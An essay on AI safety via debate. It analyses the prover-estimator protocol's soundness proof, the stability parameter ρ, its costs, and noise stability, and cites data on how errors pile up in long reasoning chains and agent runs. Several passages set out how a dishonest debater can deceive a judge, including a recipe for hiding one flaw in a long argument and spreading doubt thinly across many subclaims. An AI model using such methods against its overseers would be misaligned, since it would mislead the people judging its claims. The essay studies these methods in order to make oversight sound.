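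Alice's own reward is one of these tests, which limits her average gain in a round. Her consistency reward depends on answers drawn from Bob's new distribution. Replacing those answers with the true ones changes her average reward by less than δ. The reward then compares the true answer to the claim with p, the probability Bob gave the claim a round earlier. Bob's earlier probabilities were also indistinguishable from the truth, so replacing the true answer with a random draw that is true with probability p changes the average by less than δ again. The draw equals p on average, so the average reward is then zero. Alice therefore gains less than 2δ on average in the round, whichever subclaim she picked and whichever direction she named.

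A similar replacement shows that her opening payment is on average at most r<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus δ. Over the whole debate, the δ terms sum to the error term η in the soundness bound. The bound does not depend on how sensitive the argument is, so Bob can defeat false arguments even when they are unstable.

The protocol also prevents Alice from adapting her evidence to how the debate has gone. At the bottom of the tree, she supplies the piece of evidence that the judge checks, and she must do so without any of the debate's context. All her answers there therefore have to come from one consistent body of evidence.

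The proof shows that a Bob with such good probabilities exists by building him through repeated correction. He begins by giving all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers the same probability. If some test can still distinguish his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, he shifts them a small step in the direction that weakens the test, then adjusts them so that they again form a valid distribution. This procedure is online gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and known bounds on its performance imply that Bob needs no more corrections after about 2<sup>q</sup>/δ² steps. The finished Bob consists of this whole sequence of steps, each of which is a small computation that calls Alice.

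The procedure "cannot be run", as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, because each correction requires the true answers, and finding those could take exponentially more computation than the debaters have. They have proved that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training has to find him some other way. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau raised the possibility that the existence of small Bobs is too weak a result to matter in practice, which the proof can't settle. Ordinary training gives Bob much less information than the construction does, since each debate reveals only the judge's verdict on a single claim at the bottom.

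The construction also works only for a fixed Alice, so Bob may have to change when she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a Bob who has already adapted to her.

### The price of a large ρ

An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> when the stake on the judge's verdict is 1. At depth d = 5, this is 1/64 for ρ = 2, 1/4,096 for ρ = 4, and 1/64,000,000 for ρ = 20, which is the value of ρ for an AND of twenty true subclaims. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not help, because the random variation in the payoffs grows with them.

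A small payoff also requires a larger Bob. The bound on a lying Alice's payoff includes the error term η, which must be well below the guaranteed payoff for honesty to earn her noticeably more than lying. Bob's size grows as 1/η², and therefore as ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>.

The table shows both effects at depth 5. The last column gives the number of debates needed to measure Alice's average payoff with a typical error of half the guaranteed amount, assuming payoffs vary by about 0.1 between debates.

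| ρ | Guaranteed payoff | Factor in Bob's size (ρ<sup>12</sup>) | Debates needed to measure the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/64 | 4,096 | about 160 |
| 4 | 1/4,096 | 17 million | about 670,000 |
| 20 | 1/64,000,000 | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a more favourable measure, the number of debates before training gets any useful signal, which they put at around ρ<sup>d</sup>. They compare it with ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random. With twenty subclaims per claim and five levels, he would find a single hidden flaw once in 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, debates. Prover-estimator debate reduces this to the order of 1,024 debates for ρ = 4 and 32 for ρ = 2. For ANDs of twenty true subclaims, where ρ equals q, the number is no lower than with random picking. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses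 human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> verdicts.

### The price of width

Even a perfectly stable argument becomes expensive if it has many subclaims per claim. In the corrected proof, Bob's size is at most a constant times

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each step may call Alice. The number of corrections, the number of probabilities that change in each correction, and the number of probabilities Bob has to state at the end each contribute a factor of 2<sup>q</sup>. With two subclaims per claim, the product of these factors is 64. With five it is 32,768, and with ten it is about a billion.

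Part of this overhead is probably unavoidable. In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) studied a closely related task from cryptography: imitating ℓ bits of side information so well that a class of tests cannot tell the imitation from the original. They proved that if the imitator can use the tests only by running them, it must be larger than the tests by a factor of at least about 2<sup>ℓ</sup>/ε², where ε is the permitted difference. Bob's q answers correspond to ℓ = q, which suggests that any method with this restriction would still have an overhead of 2<sup>q</sup>, though perhaps not 2<sup>3q</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an existing method whose overhead grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but also grows with the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks.

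Bob is also larger than Alice in this construction, which long seemed inevitable. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) lists three published arguments that an imitator must be larger than the tests it passes, and shows that all three fail if the size limit may depend on what is being imitated. In the paper's example, an imitator passes tests as large as the 100th power of its size. But the imitator's size can be as large as n raised to the power 10<sup>300</sup>, so the result offers no practical way to make Bob smaller.

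The penalty for width affects the kind of argument that stability favours most, a vote among many pieces of evidence. The vote among 90 papers on a drug has ρ = 4, but with q = 90 the factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is about 10<sup>81</sup>. Alice can present the same case as a narrow tree. To show that at least 46 papers are sound and favourable, she might claim that at least 23 of the first 45 are, and at least 23 of the other 45. After at most seven such halvings, each claim concerns one paper. Every node is an AND of two true subclaims, with ρ = 2. The factor for width falls from 10<sup>81</sup> to 64, but her guaranteed payoff also falls, from 1/4² = 1/16 to 1/2<sup>8</sup> = 1/256.

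These sizes are all upper limits from one construction. A much smaller language model that estimates probabilities directly, without listing every combination of answers, might do just as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### What training should lead to

In Theorem 6.2, Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine completeness and soundness into a statement about the end of training. The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy, anticipating the other's best response, and the other then plays that response. Alice must commit first because the construction of Bob's strategy requires hers to be fixed.

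Let P be the guaranteed payoff 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> and s a small number, such as 0.01. Suppose that nearly all questions have a stable, A-provable decomposition, that Bob's error term η is sP, and that both debaters are within sP of their best possible payoffs. According to the corrected proof, Alice then gets less than a share 5s of the questions wrong, or less than 5% for s = 0.01. If she were wrong on a share w, a well-chosen strategy for Bob would hold her average payoff to about (1 − w)P. She could earn almost P by switching to the honest strategy. At equilibrium she has little to gain from switching, so w must be small.

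The "nearly all" condition is strict because the honest strategy can lose far more than P on a question without a suitable argument, as in the example of the hundred functions. A few such questions can cancel the gains from many others. The 2025 version of the theorem allowed each condition to fail on at most a fraction sP/4 of questions. With ρ = 4, depth 5 and s = 0.01, that is about one question in 1.6 million. If Alice can recognise the unsuitable questions, she can guarantee a payoff of at least zero on them by saying "about right" in every round, but the theorem does not assume that she can recognise them.

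Brown-Cohen and colleagues also conclude that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. By the soundness bound, her share of correct answers is at least (average payoff − η)/P. If she averages 0.9P and η is 0.01P, she must be right on at least 89% of the questions. The developers can work this out without knowing the correct answer to any of them.

However, this inference depends on how well Bob is trained. The bound applies when Bob has adapted to Alice, and a poorly trained Bob may reward a dishonest Alice as much as an honest one. A low average reward is harder to interpret, since Alice may be answering wrongly or may have true answers for which she can find no stable argument. The developers also have to measure the average precisely enough to distinguish P from zero, which for ρ = 4 and depth 5 requires several hundred thousand judged debates.

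## Is stability the same as resistance to random noise?

The debate condition resembles noise stability, an older and much better-studied property that measures how often a conclusion survives when a few of its inputs change at random. But a rule can be very stable in one sense and very unstable in the other. For example, a rule that needs all of its 101 subclaims to be true is extremely noise-stable by the usual measure, but it has ρ = 101 when they are all true.

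### Flipping inputs at random

The standard textbook on the subject is O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, who explains noise stability with an election. Each of q voters picks one of two candidates by tossing a fair coin, and a voting rule f turns the list of votes x into a winner. A faulty machine then reverses each vote independently with probability ε, which gives a slightly different list y. The noise sensitivity of the rule is the probability that the fault changes the winner:

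NS<sub>ε</sub>(f) = P[f(x) ≠ f(y)].

For an argument, the votes are the answers to the subclaims and f is the rule that settles the claim.

Noise stability expresses noise sensitivity as a correlation. If each vote is +1 or −1, a vote and its recorded copy have correlation κ = 1 − 2ε. The noise stability of f is then the average of f(x)f(y), which equals 1 − 2NS<sub>ε</sub>(f). Most of the literature writes ρ for κ, which is confusing here because a κ near 1 means very little noise, while a large ρ in the debate condition means a fragile argument.

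An input's influence is the probability, over random votes, that flipping that input alone would change the outcome. When flips are so rare that two almost never occur together, noise sensitivity is about ε times the sum of the influences.

The table gives the values for four rules. A dictator rule outputs the value of one fixed input. Parity is true if an odd number of inputs are true.

| Rule | Influence of each input | Noise sensitivity | With q = 101 and ε = 0.1 |
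|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 for one input, 0 for the others | ε | 10% |
| Parity | 1 | (1 − (1 − 2ε)<sup>q</sup>)/2 | 50% |
| Majority | about 0.8/√q | about arccos(1 − 2ε)/π for large q | about 20% |
| AND | 2/2<sup>q</sup> | (2/2<sup>q</sup>)(1 − (1 − ε)<sup>q</sup>) | less than 10<sup>−30</sup> |

O'Donnell derives the majority formula from the central limit theorem. With many voters, the margins in the real and recorded votes behave like two normally distributed quantities with correlation κ. Two such quantities have opposite signs with probability arccos(κ)/π.

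For small ε, this is close to (2/π)√ε. The square root comes from near ties. Random votes typically leave a margin of around √q, and reversing about εq of them typically shifts the margin by around √(εq). The chance that the shift is larger than the margin is therefore on the order of √ε. In a very large election, an error rate of 1% changes the winner 6.4% of the time, which is about 6 times the error rate. An error rate of 0.01% changes the winner 0.64% of the time, which is about 64 times the error rate.

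### Majority Is Stablest

Among balanced rules, which are true half the time on random votes, dictators are the most noise-stable. O'Donnell proves this by writing a rule as a weighted sum of parities. Noise multiplies the contribution of a parity of k inputs by κ<sup>k</sup>, so it shrinks parities of many inputs the most. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and a balanced rule has no constant term. A balanced rule is therefore most stable when all its weight is on single inputs, and the only true-or-false rules like this are dictators and their negations.

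Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, wanted to know which rules are the most stable among those that really depend on many inputs. They proved a conjecture known as Majority Is Stablest, which had come out of research on how well algorithms can approximate certain hard problems on graphs. Suppose a rule is balanced and no input has an influence above some small number τ. Its noise stability is then at most

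(2/π) arcsin κ + an error that vanishes as τ goes to 0.

The first term is the value for a majority vote among very many voters. So if a fault reverses each vote with probability 0.1, any balanced rule without an influential voter changes its outcome in at least about 20% of cases. According to *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012), low-influence rules come close to the bound only if they are close to weighted majorities, in which some votes count for more than others. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* shows that if an extra vote for a candidate never hurts that candidate, a rule that withstands noise must be correlated with some weighted majority.

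Despite its name, the theorem is not a reason to build debate arguments out of majority votes. It assumes random inputs and independent noise, and a debate has neither. It also requires every influence to be small, which rules out the nodes with few subclaims that debates need. The influences of a balanced rule add up to at least 1, so with five subclaims at least one has an influence of 0.2 or more. The theorem gives no useful bound for such a node, because its error term shrinks only as fast as log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ). That is still 0.19 when every influence is one in a million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

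### Random answers and true answers

Noise sensitivity averages over all possible lists of answers, most of which are irrelevant to the argument, whereas the stability condition in debate applies only at the correct answers.

For a majority vote, the average is determined largely by near ties. About 16% of elections with 101 random votes end 51 to 50, and in these, changing any one of the 51 winning votes would reverse the result. In the other 84%, no single vote could reverse it. The average number of decisive votes, which equals the sum of the influences, is therefore about 0.16 × 51, or 8. Fewer than one in a thousand such elections split two to one or wider. The square-root law is therefore compatible with a two-thirds majority having ρ = 4 however many subclaims take part, because an argument with two-thirds support is much less fragile than random answers are on average.

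For an AND, by contrast, averaging over random answers makes the argument look more stable than it is. Random answers make about half of the 101 subclaims false, so flipping a few of them cannot make the conclusion true. But suppose Alice correctly claims that a program has no bugs because none of its 101 functions has one. The correct answers are then the one list out of 2<sup>101</sup> in which every subclaim is true, and a single error overturns the conclusion.

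A theorem Peres proved in 1999 shows how little the average reveals about stability. It covers every rule that compares a weighted sum of votes with a threshold, including AND, OR and majority. In O'Donnell's version, if each vote flips with probability 1%, the outcome of any such rule changes in at most 10% of cases. Yet arguments that use these rules can have any degree of stability at the correct answers, from ρ = 1 to ρ = q.

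### Independent errors and correlated errors

O'Donnell also defines the noise operator, which starts from one fixed list of answers instead of averaging over starting lists. It flips each answer independently at random and takes the average outcome. If the fixed list contains the correct answers, this is much closer to the debate condition. The remaining difference is that the flips are independent, whereas the condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows any correlation between errors.

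Suppose all 101 subclaims are true and the claim is true if most of them are. Bob would have to be wrong about at least 51 subclaims to get the claim wrong. If he is wrong about each subclaim independently with probability 0.1, he makes about ten errors on average, and the probability that he makes 51 or more is about 10<sup>−24</sup>.

Now suppose Bob's errors are correlated. With probability 0.198 he supposes that 51 of the subclaims, chosen at random, are all false, and otherwise he supposes that all 101 are true. Each subclaim is among the 51 with probability 51/101, so he is wrong about it with probability 0.198 × 51/101 = 0.1, as before. But his probability for the conclusion is wrong by 0.198. Someone who looked at one subclaim at a time could not distinguish this Bob from the one whose errors are independent.

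The table compares this argument with three others, each with an error probability of 0.1 on every subclaim.

| Argument with 101 subclaims | ρ | Chance of a wrong conclusion with independent errors | Chance with the worst correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all true | 1.98 | about 10<sup>−24</sup> | 19.8% |
| Majority, 51 true and 50 false | 51 | about 45% | 100% |
| AND, all true | 101 | 99.998% | 100% |
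| One true subclaim decides, the rest are irrelevant | 1 | 10% | 10% |

(The 19.8% in the first row resembles majority's noise sensitivity of about 20% only by coincidence. With errors of 1%, the worst correlated errors overturn the unanimous vote 2% of the time, while its noise sensitivity is about 5%.)

In the closely split vote, independent errors do a lot of damage, but they partly cancel because some of them add votes for the claim. A dishonest Bob avoids errors that add votes, so he can make the conclusion certainly wrong with an error of 1/51, or about 2%, on each true subclaim. Independent errors at that rate on all the subclaims would overturn the vote about 35% of the time.

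Whether the errors are independent makes little difference for the AND, especially if they are rare. With an error probability of 0.001 on each subclaim, independent errors defeat the conclusion 9.6% of the time and the worst arrangement defeats it 10.1% of the time. The gap is small because a single error is enough to defeat the conclusion, so Bob does best by never making two at once, and rare independent errors seldom coincide.

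Correlation can even help. Suppose one shared cause, such as a misread specification, makes all the answers wrong at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves them all correct. Each of the four arguments in the table then fails 10% of the time. Compared with independent errors, this is much better for the AND but much worse for the unanimous vote.

The choice of error model can therefore reverse the ranking of two arguments. A unanimous vote of 101 subclaims is far safer than relying on one of them if errors are independent, but about twice as bad if the estimator arranges its errors.

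### When the noise model is useful

The debate condition covers independent errors, among other arrangements of errors, so a ρ-stable node also withstands independent noise at the correct answers, within the same bound of ρε. But a node can withstand independent noise without being ρ-stable, as the unanimous vote shows.

A simulation with independent errors can thus show that an argument is unstable, but not that it is stable. If errors at rate ε overturn the conclusion with probability p, then ρ is at least p/ε. For the AND of 101 true subclaims, a simulation at ε = 0.001 would give a lower bound of about 96, close to the true value. For the 51-to-50 vote it would give about 47, against a true value of 51. For the unanimous vote it would give practically 0, because overturning that vote takes coordinated errors, which independent flips almost never produce.

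The noise model works well for honest, unrelated mistakes. If 101 people each check a different test result and occasionally misread one, the model correctly predicts that their majority verdict will almost never be wrong. It also gives a reasonable estimate of how an honest estimator's scattered mistakes would affect a conclusion, provided the calculation starts from the argument's actual answers instead of random ones.

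It becomes misleading once the errors are correlated. A dishonest Bob correlates them deliberately, because this lets him deny the conclusion while doubting each subclaim as little as possible. Errors can also be correlated without any dishonesty. If all 101 results came from one miscalibrated instrument, their agreement would not protect against the miscalibration. In both cases, an estimate that assumes independent errors understates the chance that a vote is wrong, by a factor of about 10<sup>23</sup> for the unanimous vote above.

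## Why do long chains of reasoning tend to be unstable?

Every step in a chain of reasoning has to be correct for the conclusion to follow. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each wrong with probability 1%. If the errors are independent, the chain fails with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If all the errors have one shared cause, such as a mismeasured constant that every step uses, the steps are all wrong together, so the chain fails only 1% of the time. If no two errors occur together, exactly one step is always wrong, so the chain fails with probability 100%.

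| Steps, each wrong with probability 1% | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 100% |

We can only conclude from the steps' error rates that the chain's chance of failure lies between the largest of those rates and their sum. A dishonest estimator will choose errors that make it equal the sum, which is why an AND of q true subclaims has ρ = q.

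### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano encountered long chains of reasoning in their 2020 debate experiments. Their debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs or a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater supported an answer with answers to subquestions, which rested on further subquestions, and the debate followed one branch of this tree down to a question the judge could decide.

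Barnes and Christiano believed that for every physics problem they studied, they could build a tree for a wrong answer and make the flaw in the tree hard to find without reading every node. At the early branching points, they could not tell which half contained the mistake.

The honest trees were long and conjunctive too. Each already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any one of many nodes could undermine the whole argument. The two sides barely disagreed about individual leaves. The largest gap was between an honest answer of about 100% and a dishonest answer of 96%. But if there are 25 such leaves, a debater can doubt each by only 4%, claim that exactly one is false, and so deny the conclusion completely.

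A judge can hardly tell whether a claim deserves a probability of 100% or 96%. The experimenters scored probabilities with a logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under this rule, a judge choosing between 99.9% and 96% should favour the higher figure only if she is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano likewise estimated that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

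One proposed explanation for the length of honest arguments is that an expert may reach an answer quickly, using concepts and instincts built up over many problems. To convince a layperson, she has to justify those instincts or do without them, and either way the argument gets longer. So on many questions, an expert can reasonably be 90% confident in her answer but can't write out an argument for laypeople that deserves the same confidence.

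They concluded that a debate that picks its branches at random can be trusted either when the argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The second case is an early, informal version of stability.

These findings come from a small number of worked examples. Barnes said at the time that she had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the flawed arguments. In 2025 she added that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

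### A recipe for hiding one flaw

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build a flawed argument of this kind for almost any answer:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, which may be false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is correct and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should be the sort of claim an honest debater would make, and substantial enough to support the answer.
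3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Treat each of these two claims as a new answer to be defended, and repeat.

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can support a false conclusion with claims that are each very likely to be true. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it cannot imply the false statement F, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The debater can then split each claim the same way, using new statements B and C. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each 99.2% likely to be true, but F is still certainly false.

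The recipe thus produces the last column of the table, where errors never overlap. A judge who inspects one claim can hardly tell the resulting argument from an honest one made of 128 true claims.

Barnes wrote in 2025 that the recipe might not work for every proposition, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. It needs subclaims that neither debater can settle, and there may be few of these in a subject that one debater knows well.

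### Barnes's objection and the corrected definition

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes objected in response that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors accumulate. She proposed instead that an argument must be both stable and compact, and that these two properties trade off against each other. In her view, the important factor is how fast the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate explores the tree.

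Irving replied that there is also a third requirement, A-provability, which means that the prover must be able to answer the subclaims. Without it, stability would be easy to get. Mathematicians can re-encode a problem as a polynomial over a finite field, which spreads the evidence for the answer over a huge number of separate points. That evidence could form a stable argument, but no debater could work out the answers at those points.

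Barnes also questioned the hope that there is usually a compact and stable argument for whatever the debaters know. Her counterexample, which she credits to Christiano, was a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly even when there is no short argument for the translation that a person could check. She thought such cases might be rare. On the main point, she held that the protocol did not solve the 2020 physics examples. Irving said his group hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for the problem.

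The corrected definition of July 2026 allows arguments in which errors accumulate, but gives them a high ρ and a correspondingly large penalty. If Alice lists all the steps of a 100-step chain at once, her guaranteed payoff is 1/100² = 1/10,000, and the width factor in Bob's size is about 10<sup>90</sup>. If she repeatedly splits the chain in half, as with the 90 papers on a drug, her payoff rises to 1/256 and the width factor falls to 64.

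Splitting makes the debate feasible, but it does not reduce the number of debates needed for a useful training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this number as ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is 100 for the flat list and 128 for the halved chain. The formula expresses Barnes's trade-off between stability and compactness. The halved chain is more stable at each node, but its tree is deeper by just enough to cancel the benefit.

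### Forecasts with many premises

Forecasts are often chains too. For example, Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and shows what happens if every figure is off by ten percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
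|---|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
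| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1.6%** | **13%** |

Ten-point errors are modest for questions like these, but they change the result by a factor of eight. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Multiplying the figures is valid here because each is conditional on the premises before it. Conditional probabilities account for how the errors are correlated, which marginal probabilities do not. But people often multiply without conditioning properly. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived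 at 2%. Trump won it the following year.

A candidate who survives the first stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chances at the later stages should rise. If they rise from 50% through 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to 95%, the product is 14% instead of 2%. Yudkowsky gives two more reasons why long lists of stages produce estimates that are too low. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, and they forget that an outcome may happen without some of the stages.

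The fallacy helps a dishonest Bob. If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, Bob can give each a marginal probability of 5/6 and still deny the conclusion entirely. This gives Alice, who chooses the decomposition, a reason to use as few premises as she can. Arguing against the forecast is easier, because if Alice can show that one premise is false, her argument has ρ = 1 however many premises the forecast has.

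### How errors accumulate in language models

AI systems now carry out long chains of steps themselves, so researchers can observe how errors in such chains are actually related. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the independent case. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

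ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in each step can therefore greatly extend the chain.

The experimenters then tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later ones, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The best of them, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy.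 Under the formula, that means an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

In realistic tasks, errors cluster strongly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents. Human annotators marked where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The result for reasoning models is compatible with this because Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, even if the running total was already wrong, whereas an agent has to work with the consequences of a wrong decision.

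Because errors cluster, more chains are free of mistakes than if errors were independent. If only the previous step affects the next in software engineering, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, and a run of average length (28 steps) has a 42% chance of containing no mistake. With independent errors at the same rate, that chance would be only 25%.

Other results also speak against a constant, independent error rate:

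- *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.
- Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to their origin, using a language model as annotator. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and the agents usually did not act on it.
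- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks which take two minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes a pattern in which runs either go well or go badly wrong, and finds that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

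Long chains are thus often more reliable in practice than the independent calculation implies, and they improve as models do, but this does not make them stable. A model that errs once in 10,000 steps will complete a 100-step chain correctly 99% of the time, yet the chain still has ρ = 100. This is because ρ depends on how thinly Bob can spread his doubt across the steps, and he can spread it just as thinly when every step is correct.

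The agent studies also suggest that flaws are hard to locate outside contrived arguments too. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, although detecting that a run had failed was easier. A much smaller model they trained for this task outperformed all six, so training can at least improve the skill. If debaters became good enough at it, they could refute a flawed chain by pointing to the flaw, which would distinguish obfuscated chains from honest ones.

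### Having proofs checked by machine

A mathematical proof is the extreme case of a chain, since it can have millions of elementary steps and a single wrong one can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that any checkable proof splits naturally into halves, with ρ = 2 at every node. A million-step proof takes about 20 levels of splitting, so the guaranteed payoff is about one in two million, and getting a useful signal takes about a million debates.

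They suggest leaving such proofs out of the debate. The debaters would write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof, and would debate only the fuzzier claims. The checker goes through the entire chain rather than sampling from it, so nobody has to search for a flaw or estimate how likely one is. The proof becomes a single claim, "this file passes the checker", which the judge can settle by running the checker. If Bob gives that claim a probability of 0.9, Alice can pick it and collect the full difference.

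Writing large proofs in a form that software can check used to take experts years, which would have made the suggestion impractical for training. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. He and a large team did not finish a machine-checked version until 2014. AI systems can write many such proofs, so the suggestion is now more practical.

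A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had completed the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills more than 10,000 pages. The quasithin case had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Under the AND rule, which requires every step to hold, the gap defeated the proof as written, yet the theorem was true. A judge who finds a flawed step in a mathematical proof therefore has weaker evidence against its conclusion than the AND rule implies.

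When a machine checks the proof, people only have to judge whether the formal statement means what the debaters say. A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification omits the behaviour that matters. The claim about what the statement means is usually far shorter than the proof, so it is suitable for debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it optimistic to hope that every relevant problem either depends precisely on its steps, as proofs do, or rests on plenty of noisy evidence, as much of science does. The physics arguments of 2020 fit neither description well. They were long and every step had to hold, but the steps were judgments in ordinary language about forces and motion, which a debater would first have to turn into a formal model. The debaters could then dispute whether the model fits the iceberg, and the argument that it does may be another long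 chain.

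## What happens when the true answer lies close to a threshold?

Some conclusions are unstable because someone argues for them through a long chain of reasoning, and others because the facts lie close to the point where the answer changes.

Suppose again that 90 papers on a drug show that it works if more than 45 of them are sound and favourable. If 60 are, the answer is clear, but Alice can still argue for it badly by picking 46 of the 60 and claiming that every one of them is sound. That would prove a majority, but her argument is now an AND with ρ = 46, so it fails if even one of those claims is false. She can repair it by using all 60 papers, which lowers ρ to 4.

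If only 46 papers are favourable, ρ is 46 again, and this time she has no spare papers to bring in because the true answer is itself close to the threshold. Repeated halving doesn't help either, since it takes up to seven levels with ρ = 2 at each, and 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 is worse than 46.

### How the margin determines ρ

The formula for majority votes extends to any threshold. Suppose a claim is true if more than a share t of its subclaims are true, and a share f really are. If m = f − t is the margin, putting t in place of one half gives

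ρ ≈ f/(f − t) = 1 + t/m.

If the claim is false, the margin is t − f, and Bob has to turn false subclaims true. These make up a share 1 − f of the total, so

ρ ≈ (1 − f)/(t − f) = 1 + (1 − t)/m.

| Threshold (t) | Margin (m) | ρ if the claim is true | ρ if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 19 | 3 |
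| 0.9 | 0.01 | 91 | 11 |

Halving a small margin nearly doubles ρ. If the threshold isn't one half, ρ also depends on which side of the threshold the true answer is on. Suppose a regulator allows a drug only if more than 90% of patients tolerate it. If 91% do, the correct argument for allowing it has ρ = 91, because Bob can spread his doubt over the 91% who tolerate it. If 89% do, the correct argument for refusing it has ρ = 11, because he has to concentrate his errors on the 11% who don't.

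### A very close election

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 US presidential election, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many people would have had to act differently to change who became president. The count is 538 if Floridians who did not vote had voted for Al Gore. If Bush voters had switched to Gore instead, 269 would have been enough, since each switch changes the margin by two.

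Suppose Alice argues that Bush won Florida, with one subclaim for each ballot. About 2.9 million ballots were for Bush, and 269 errors among them would overturn the result, so ρ is about 10,800. Bob can deny Bush's victory while doubting each of those ballots by less than one part in 10,000.

Nationally, Gore received 543,895 more votes than Bush. That was also a close result, but the same calculation gives a ρ of about 190 for the claim that Gore won the popular vote. The choice of president depended on a much smaller margin because, in the Electoral College, nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state.

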